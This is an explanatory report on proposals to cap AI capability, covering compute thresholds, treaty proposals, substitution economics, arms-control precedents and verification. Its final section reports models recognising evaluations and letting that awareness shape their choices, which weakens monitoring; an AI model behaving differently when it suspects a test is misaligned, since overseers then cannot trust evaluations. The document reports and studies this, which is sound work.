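# Conditions for Binding, Verifiable and Self-Enforcing Caps on AI Capability

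## What would a cap on AI capability limit, and what would make it hold?

A cap on AI capability is an upper limit on what AI systems may become able to do. Its advocates fear that systems much more capable than people would escape human control, and most of them picture the cap as part of an agreement between the United States, China and the other countries that could build such systems. Capability has no agreed unit, so nearly every proposal limits something countable that capability depends on: the computation that goes into a system, the chips that do the computing, the electricity the chips use, or the number of copies that run at once. Arms control treaties similarly limit missiles and launchers because inspectors can count them, unlike military strength.

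A cap on AI capability can fail in several ways. Developers may substitute other inputs for the restricted one. Outsiders may be unable to tell who is complying. And because no world government can enforce the cap, it may collapse once one party sees an advantage in breaking it.

### What capability depends on

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its numerical settings in many small steps until its predictions are accurate. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, distinguishes a model's performance, a technical score for how much error it makes on data it has not seen, from its capabilities, the concrete tasks it can complete. As developers add computation, performance improves smoothly, but capabilities sometimes improve in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, got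 almost no arithmetic problems right until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when scores rose well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. A user who needs the correct answer still sees the jump, however, so a limit on computation limits capabilities only roughly.

Computation is also only one of the inputs to AI capability. It requires chips and electricity, so the three tend to grow together, though newer chips do more work per watt. Models also need data to learn from and algorithms, which are the methods for training and running them. People develop these algorithms with the help of AI systems, which now do a good part of the work.

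The proportions between these inputs can shift. The law journal article cites estimates that better algorithms for language models contributed as much every nine months as doubling the training computation. Researchers measure this as effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer is limited to 10^24 operations and its algorithms become twice as efficient, its effective compute rises to 2 × 10^24. The article also cites a forecast that language models will have used up all public human-written text some time between 2026 and 2032, after which extra computation would improve models less unless developers found a substitute, such as text generated by other models.

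Developers use computation both to train a model and to run it once it is finished. Most of the training effort has traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. Fine-tuning on narrower material then improves particular skills. Running the model, or inference, takes far less computation per request, but a popular model answers so many requests that the total can exceed the computation used in training by several orders of magnitude. The two stages call for different limits. A cap on training limits how good the best model can get, while a cap on inference limits how fast a finished model works and how many copies can work at once. A cap on inference also restrains capability, because a model often does better on a hard problem when it can compute for longer.

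### Measuring computation

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where adding one to the exponent means ten times as much.

The customary yardstick for speed is the Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022 that performs about 10^15 operations per second. A thousand of them perform 10^18. A training run of 10^24 FLOP on those thousand chips therefore takes

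10^24 FLOP ÷ 10^18 FLOP/s = 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days. Real runs never keep the chips fully busy, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At one-third use the same run takes about 35 days. Analysts convert faster and slower chips into H100-equivalents so that they can add up a mixed stock. Electricity follows from the same count: Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, put a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 10 megawatts. The thousand chips in the example would draw about 1 megawatt, and the 12-day run would use some 280 megawatt-hours.

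Whether a model is legal can depend on which computation is counted, and there is no agreed standard. Customary estimates cover only the final pre-training run. The European Union's rule also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argues for a worldwide bar on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. The rules in its *Appendixes* are broader still and would count every computation that could have affected the model, back to the last point where a person made a significant change.

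Suppose a developer uses 10^23 FLOP to train a small model on material generated by a larger model, which took 10^26 FLOP to train. The usual count for the small model is 10^23 FLOP, while Aguirre's is slightly more than 10^26. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore permit the small model under the usual count but forbid it under Aguirre's.

### Thresholds in law, which cap nothing

Governments already use FLOP thresholds, but to impose safety and reporting duties rather than to cap capability. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report critical safety incidents, and those with large revenues must also publish a framework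 for managing catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also imposed reporting duties above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it.

These are thresholds, which trigger duties when crossed. A company that fulfils the duties may train a model as large as it can afford. The law journal article recommends using thresholds this way, as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", because training computation tracks risk too loosely to base decisions on it alone. A cap is an upper limit that nobody may exceed, even by fulfilling such duties. Some of the literature calls both thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, distinguish "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring.

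### Binding, verifiable, self-enforcing

A cap is binding when it holds capability down because other inputs cannot make up for the capped one. A limit on the number of boats in a fishery does not bind the catch if owners obey it but fit larger engines and wider nets and so catch more fish. The worry for AI is that developers under a cap on computation would similarly turn to better algorithms, better data or more researchers.

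Whether a cap holds capability down has little to do with whether it is legally binding, meaning that courts or treaty law oblige people to follow it. A law against training runs above 10^27 FLOP doesn't limit anyone while the largest developer is using only a tenth of that much compute in its runs, but a shortage of chips can hold capability down without any law.

A cap is verifiable when an outsider can check it, with known error rates and soon enough to respond. A town can check a height limit on buildings from the street. The surveyor's margin of error is small, and construction is slow enough for the town to stop the work before a building exceeds the limit. A limit on how much water each household draws from its own well is harder to check, because the town would need a meter on every pump, and a reading at the end of a dry summer would come too late to respond. With an AI cap, a missed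 violation may give a rival a lead that nobody can reverse, and a false alarm may wreck the agreement.

A cap is self-enforcing when it lasts without a higher authority. This can happen because no party gains by breaking it. For example, two shops on one street might agree to close on Sundays, though neither could take the other to court for opening. Each knows that if it opens once, the other will open every Sunday from then on, so both stay closed as long as one good Sunday is worth less than all the trade they would lose later. The limit can also be built into the thing it limits, as with a hire van whose engine will not take it past 100 kilometres an hour. Similarly, Aguirre suggests chips that must regularly obtain fresh permission to keep computing.

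### The caps on the table

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on advanced AI, four of which give figures for a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, sets the lowest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, allows ten times as much. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's proposal share the highest figure. The running times in the table are calculated as above, for 10,000 H100s at one-third use.

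| Proposal | Cap on training | Time to reach it on 10,000 H100s | Cap on speed | Where licensing or monitoring starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 3.5 days | none | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 35 days | none | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 9.5 years | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 9.5 years | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s |

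The proposed caps on training differ by a factor of a thousand. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the threshold at which European duties begin, and it would forbid companies from repeating runs they completed years ago. A cap of 10^27 is ten times California's threshold and would allow much larger models than those the law already singles out. The lower cap is more likely to bind, but it is also harder to verify, because a thousand chips can reach it in about five weeks, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect only facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Scher and colleagues therefore include their cap in a full draft treaty, which also sets a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on training that a developer adds to a finished model.

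Miotti and colleagues' cap on speed amounts to 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's to 100,000. Aguirre's applies to a system in operation. The computation behind each new output, divided by the time since the last one, may not exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. A cap on speed would also slow training if it covered the machines used for training. A cluster running continuously at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to accumulate 10^27 FLOP, which would give inspectors a good deal of time.

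In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), Aguirre calls computation, measured in FLOP, a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, and capability in turn a proxy for risk. He expects that as chips get faster, a fixed limit on speed will catch ever smaller clusters and eventually single chips, and that better algorithms may force the limit down. He proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could lower or raise the cap. He thinks the scheme would be hard to set up quickly but "absolutely" doable, largely because so few companies make the chips.

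### Where politics stood in late 2026

By early December 2026 no government had put a cap on AI capability into force. The closest thing in American policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed on 29 September. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

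In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States for security risks criticizes the accord by the committee's own standard. The committee may accept an agreement with a company only if the terms are effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. In the accord, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls, and nobody can show that a company has broken a provision worded that way. The accord also doesn't change the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing more capable systems.

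The accord now includes some dated commitments, but none limits what the companies may build. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. It defines superintelligence by capability, covering any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition targets the danger directly rather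 than through a proxy, but the agency would have to establish what a given system can do, and capability is hard to measure. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill long odds in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between the accord and the ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants legislation to slow development instead. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, his plan would require companies to assess risks before training, submit to outside tests that could lead the government to block a model,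 admit independent evaluators, and meet safety standards before advancing further. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

The waiting period is the part that most resembles a cap, but it limits how quickly one generation of models can follow another, not how much each improves on the last. A 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, each helping to build the next, and a 60-day wait at most six. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of only 14 days, and that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

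Any worldwide cap would need both the United States and China, and their talks are at an early stage. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The arrangement includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

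Bessent said the presidents agreed at their Shenzhen meeting later that month that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

US export controls limit one determinant of AI capability for one country by restricting the chips that Chinese buyers can obtain. In November the United States tightened the controls, which now also cover Chinese firms that rent chips in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing capacity by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. China's commerce ministry says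 the new restrictions violate the understandings between the two presidents, who are due to meet again in December at the G20 in Florida.

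## When can other inputs make up for a capped one?

Whether a cap binds depends on how well other inputs can replace the capped one. A farmer short of tractors can hire people to dig, and with enough people can work any field. A taxi firm limited to ten cars can hire more drivers, but once the cars are on the road day and night, another driver adds nothing. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma).

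### The ceiling

σ measures how far a producer who wants to keep costs down shifts from one input to another when their prices change. Suppose wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of machines. If σ is 2, the producer will use about 2 per cent more machines per worker. If σ is 0.5, the increase is about half a per cent. The standard formula with σ built in is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

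Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is the capped input, L is the other input, and a is the weight on the capped input, between 0 and 1. When σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a).

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so L's term shrinks toward zero as L grows, leaving only the capped input's term. Output therefore approaches a ceiling. When σ is 1 or more, output rises with L without limit.

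If both inputs have equal weights and the capped one is fixed at 1, output Y depends only on the other input, L, and the elasticity of substitution, σ. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2L/(1+L). Raising L from 1 to 100 raises output from 1 to about 1.98, and output never exceeds 2. With σ = 2, the exponent is ½ and Y = (½ + ½√L)². The same increase in L raises output from 1 to about 30, and output has no upper limit.

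| σ | Output when L = 100 | Output when L = 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.9998 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

So σ below 1 guarantees a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. At σ = 0.83, the cap would still allow a 32-fold increase. The ceiling also depends on the capped input's weight, a. With σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1/a, so a weight of a tenth allows a tenfold increase. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated from 151 computer-vision models that research using deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, relies about five times as heavily on capital as American science and engineering research does. That suggests computation has a large weight, which would lower the ceiling, provided that σ is below 1.

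### Can researchers replace computation?

With a given algorithm, a developer needs a certain amount of computation to reach a certain level of capability, and adding staff doesn't reduce that amount. Staff can find algorithms that need less computation, but they have to test their ideas by running experiments, which also take computation. The formula therefore applies to research, with K as the computation available for experiments, L as the researchers' work, and Y as the rate at which algorithms improve. A ceiling on Y limits only this rate, so algorithms could keep improving indefinitely.

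A cap on computation would be most likely to fail to limit progress if AI systems did the research themselves, because the number of researchers could then grow enormously. Forecasters call the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms produce better AI researchers, who produce better algorithms, so progress keeps accelerating without more chips. If σ is well below 1, the limited computation available for experiments holds this process back.

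The research group Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives estimates from other industries for labour and physical capital, which correspond to an elasticity of substitution (σ) between about 0.45 and 0.87. If that range also applies to AI research, and labour and compute have equal weights, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could speed up progress by a factor of roughly 2 to 100.

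Forethought doubts that these figures carry over to AI. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. Manufacturers also have fewer ways round a shortage than AI laboratories, which can run smaller experiments, design them better or stop unpromising ones early. Forethought guesses that σ is between 0.83 and 1, and gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software explosion despite the shortage of computation. It bases this mainly on its judgement that a maximum speed-up below tenfold from abundant researchers is implausible, and works back from there to σ. It concedes that a sceptic could accept the lower maximum.

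Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They gathered 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the company's headcount, its average wage, the computation it used for research and the rental price of the chips it was probably using.

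Their method assumes that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and computation. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, so if companies responded by using far more computation per researcher, the two inputs are good substitutes. σ measures this response as the slope of the line that relates computation per researcher to the ratio of wages to computing prices, with both on logarithmic scales. The estimated slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

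Whitfill and Wu then tried a second specification that accounts for growth in model size. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers may have to test their ideas at close to the scale of the largest current models. The second specification therefore replaces the amount of research computation with the number of frontier-scale experiments it could support, calculated as research computation divided by training computation. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, researchers and frontier-scale experiments would be perfect complements, so adding more of one could not make up for a shortage of the other.

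The two results differ because the price of computation fell relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly. In both specifications, wages made up a shrinking share of research spending. The share spent on computation grew as computation got cheaper, which happens when buyers switch to a cheaper substitute, but the share spent on experiments grew even though they became more expensive, as happens when buyers can't do without something.

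The difference between these numbers matters greatly for a cap. At σ = 2.58, with equal weights and a fixed amount of research computation, a hundred times as many researchers would make algorithms improve about 35 times as fast, and the cap would not bind. At σ = 0, the extra researchers would make no difference, but a cap would have to cover research computation to take advantage of this bottleneck. If a treaty limited the size of a single training run but not the total computation for research, the largest permitted model would stop growing, and laboratories could run more experiments at its full scale each year. The treaty would limit neither researchers nor experiments, even if the two were perfect complements.

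The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they took a press report that OpenAI's spending on research and training in 2024 had a ratio of one to three, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments is constant, although that number is the input the second specification is about. If the true ratio was different but steady, the error would do no harm because it would shift all the observations equally, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be badly wrong.

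Later evidence suggests that the ratio was far off, at least at the end of the period. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending on computation in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. OpenAI therefore spent about nine dollars on experiments and other development work for every dollar on final runs. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the ratio of operations would be lower than the ratio of spending.

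The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of method and data. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in a different way, the first specification gave a σ of 0.89 instead of 2.58. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies a ceiling on output. With equal weights, that ceiling would be more than 300 times the starting output. Using only observations from 2020 onwards gave an estimate of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with values above or below 1. The estimate for frontier-scale experiments stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

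Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote a broader study, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the 2025 estimates inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computation and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, it also suggests asking research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

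### When the capped input does more work

Even when substitution can't raise output past the ceiling set by a cap, technical change can raise the ceiling itself. The elasticity σ describes substitution within a given technology, where the mix of inputs changes but each input does the same work as before. Technical change can increase the work an input does, which the formula represents by multiplying K by a productivity factor B. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the ceiling rises from 2 to 2B. If B doubles every year, the ceiling is 4 after one year and 64 after five, although the cap has not moved and nothing has replaced the capped input.

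Better algorithms can make up for a cap on computation, because they raise effective compute even when the number of operations is fixed. Forethought points out that the gain also feeds back into research, since a laboratory whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips.

Sceptics can object that only frontier-scale experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't make more of them possible because the best model uses those algorithms too. Forethought replies that over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer frontier-scale experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This counts against a σ of zero, since under perfect complementarity hiring more researchers could not have offset the drop in experiments.

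Technical change can also run into bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process in which total computation is the sum of two steps and AI systems can improve only one. If each step takes half of the computation, reducing one step's computation to zero only halves the total. This is the σ = 0.5 example again, with algorithms in place of inputs. They expect this kind of progress to come in spurts that fade unless AI also begins to improve the remaining step.

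*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives the clearest account of how AI might keep advancing on a fixed stock of chips. Its model treats AI research as a large set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61 in the main calculation. Human researchers can do all the tasks, while AI systems can do only some of them. The AI systems run on a fixed amount of computation. Progress can raise the share of tasks that AI can do, which Tadepalli calls capability, or the output per unit of computation on those tasks, which he calls efficiency.

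Automating more research tasks and making AI more efficient can't substitute for each other. If AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour raises research output at most about sixfold, because people still have to do the rest. If it can do nine-tenths, the limit is about 370-fold. But if AI can do nearly every task and efficiency doesn't improve, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

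Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if each doubling of cumulative research effort at least doubles efficiency and at least doubles the limit set by the human-only tasks. Tadepalli estimates that it brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is therefore more likely than capability to hold AI back, but the data don't show whether it does. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that drew the uncertain quantities at random, but Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability.

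Even if σ is low, meaning that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, a cap on chips may fail if efficiency improves quickly enough. However, Tadepalli counts only the computation that runs AI researchers, not the computation they need for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate for frontier-scale experiments is closer to the truth, a cap would hold better than Tadepalli's figures suggest. Cunningham and colleagues, using a different calculation, conclude that the feedback from AI capability to AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. For that, a one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the recent gain in productivity was about 9 per cent per point and rising.

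Tadepalli suggests that governments wishing to slow AI should target efficiency. In the model, lowering the return on efficiency research by about 6 per cent would prevent an explosion under the central estimate, but at the top of the interval the cut would have to be about 60 per cent. A cap on efficiency would also have to limit the discovery of methods, which are much harder to count than chips.

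### Plutonium, battleships and missile launchers

In arms control, some capped inputs had no substitute, while states found ways around caps on others. Fissile materials, meaning plutonium and highly enriched uranium, are as hard to replace as any input. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* describes them as "the essential materials in nuclear weapons". A state without them cannot build a bomb by hiring more physicists or buying better missiles, so σ is effectively zero. Skilled designers can use less material per weapon, but they always need some. Making the material is also the most difficult step in building a weapon, according to Nuclear Monitor's (2008) summary of the panel's findings.

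Even so, the ban on new production that the panel recommends would do little by itself to limit the states that already hold large stocks. Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues, writing about their book *Unmaking the Bomb*, estimate that the world has enough fissile material for about 200,000 simple fission weapons, and they argue for reducing the stock as well as capping it. A limit on new AI chips would have the same gap, because the chips already installed would stay in use.

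The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left room for substitution. It limited the total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships, to 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 300,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, according to Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*. But navies could build any number of smaller warships, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, so the delegates gave up on limiting their number, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018). The maximum size soon became standard for new cruisers.

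Cruisers could only partly substitute for battleships, but the naval powers were concerned enough to limit them too. The 1930 London Naval Treaty set tonnage limits for American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines (EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives a short account). An AI treaty that capped the size of each training run but not the number of runs would repeat the gap in the 1922 treaty, which limited the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers. Developers could do any number of runs just below the cap, so it would bind only if many smaller runs could not match one large run.

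Technical change was the main thing that weakened the limits on missile launchers in SALT I, the agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, gives the ceilings for land-based intercontinental missiles as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. A missile needs a launcher, so while each missile carried one warhead, limiting launchers also limited the number of warheads that missiles could deliver. But engineers had by then developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets, and SALT I did not restrict them. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreements didn't restrict bombers either, so the two countries could also substitute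 bombers for missiles.

The United States had begun deploying the Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads, in 1970. The Poseidon, a submarine missile that could carry ten, followed in 1971, according to the Naval Submarine League. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* lists 1,096 American warheads for land-based intercontinental missiles in 1969, 1,726 in 1972 and 2,251 in 1975. With 1,054 launchers, that is a rise from about one warhead per launcher to more than two. According to the official history, the arms race was "in fact exacerbated" because the agreements left MIRVs unlimited and explicitly allowed both sides to modernize their missiles. The cap can't have caused MIRVs, which came before the agreement, but it did nothing to stop them.

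James Schlesinger, who became US defence secretary in 1973, wanted the next agreement to limit throw weight, the payload a missile can carry, because a missile needs a large payload to carry several large warheads. This cap would have been more closely tied to the Soviet ability he feared, that of destroying American missiles in their silos. But technical change could weaken even this cap. Officials in his department had already argued in 1972 that more accurate guidance would let smaller warheads destroy silos and eventually remove the need for heavy payloads.

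The negotiators of an AI treaty would face a similar choice of unit. A cap on raw FLOP would not limit gains in algorithmic efficiency. Capping effective compute would account for those gains, but the parties would then have to agree on how efficient each other's algorithms had become, and companies' algorithms are among their most closely guarded secrets.

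## What can an outsider check, and how soon?

That secrecy would make a cap on effective compute hard to check, whereas a count of raw FLOP at least starts from something visible, the chips in a building. But verifying a cap takes more than a visible starting point, and a cap may meet some of the requirements and not others.

Besides known error rates and timely detection, inspectors need a physical trace, such as a building, waste heat or a ground tremor, and agreed units for counting it. They also need reason to believe that the other side has declared everything.

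Error rates matter most when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centres a year, ten of which break the rules, with a method that misses one violation in ten and wrongly flags one compliant site in twenty. They will catch nine violators and accuse about 50 innocent operators, so about five alarms in six will be false. A stricter standard of proof would reduce false accusations but miss more violators. Governments need to know both error rates to weigh this trade-off, but for AI they mostly don't, because many of the technologies for checking compliance have yet to be built or stress-tested (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

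How quickly an outsider must detect a violation depends on the cap. Between monthly inspections, a site with 10,000 H100s could train a model that breaks the lowest proposed cap, but it would need years to break the highest.

### Proving that nothing is missing

Inspectors can prove a violation with one example, but to prove that there is none, they have to rule out every place where one could be. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this asymmetric burden of proof among the main difficulties of checking AI agreements.

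Suppose a country declares 200 data centres and one of them hosts a forbidden training run. Inspectors who visit 20 sites at random have a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and they must visit 190 for a 95 per cent chance. If the run is at an undeclared site, they can visit all 200 and find nothing, and their report will be the same as it would be for an honest country.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses of computation follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. The second job requires them to account for everything that known data centres do, and to establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Finding hidden sites depends on how well outsiders can detect and count chips and buildings. Accounting for known sites depends on the margin of error, which must be much smaller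 for a low cap than for a high one.

A declared data centre with 10,000 H100s at one-third use performs about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors can account for that total only to within 5 per cent, which is an assumed figure, some 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP a month could go unexplained without raising suspicion. At that rate, a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take about ten weeks, while one of 10^27 would take almost 200 years. Any error of that order would therefore make the lowest proposed cap very hard to check at large sites.

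### Testing capability itself

These proposals stem from fears about what AI systems can do, so the most direct cap would limit that. Developers would test each new model and stop if it scored above an agreed threshold. The cap would apply however the model became so capable, so better algorithms could not erode it as they erode a cap on FLOP. This is the main argument for caps based on test scores, and it is strong if the tests are good enough.

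The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR now estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

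Test designers are struggling to keep up with AI models. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, the result gives a lower limit on its ability but not the upper limit that a cap needs. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If a treaty had set the cap at 40 hours, nobody could have determined whether that model complied.

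Harder tests are also expensive, because people have to do the tasks first to establish how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks, each 32 hours long, would take more than 3,200 hours of work and cost more than a million dollars. At the current rate of progress, the new tasks would become too easy for models within months.

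Tests can also make models look better than they are. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests with automatic grading favour clear-cut tasks, and that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter time horizons on messy real work. If so, a treaty cap based on such tests might stop a model that is nowhere near dangerous.

Capability has no standard unit, and test scores do not supply one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts scores with temperature, where one more degree is always the same amount of heat. Scores can usually rank models, but one more point may reflect a trivial improvement or an enormous one. This is less of a problem for a cap, which only has to separate models above the line from models below it. But the parties would still not know how serious it was to exceed the cap by a few points, or how much room to leave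 for error.

### When a model recognizes the test

Test scores are informative only if models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, in 96 per cent of episodes in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

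A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently. Anthropic's own audit counted only the transcripts in which readings of the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to an actual choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

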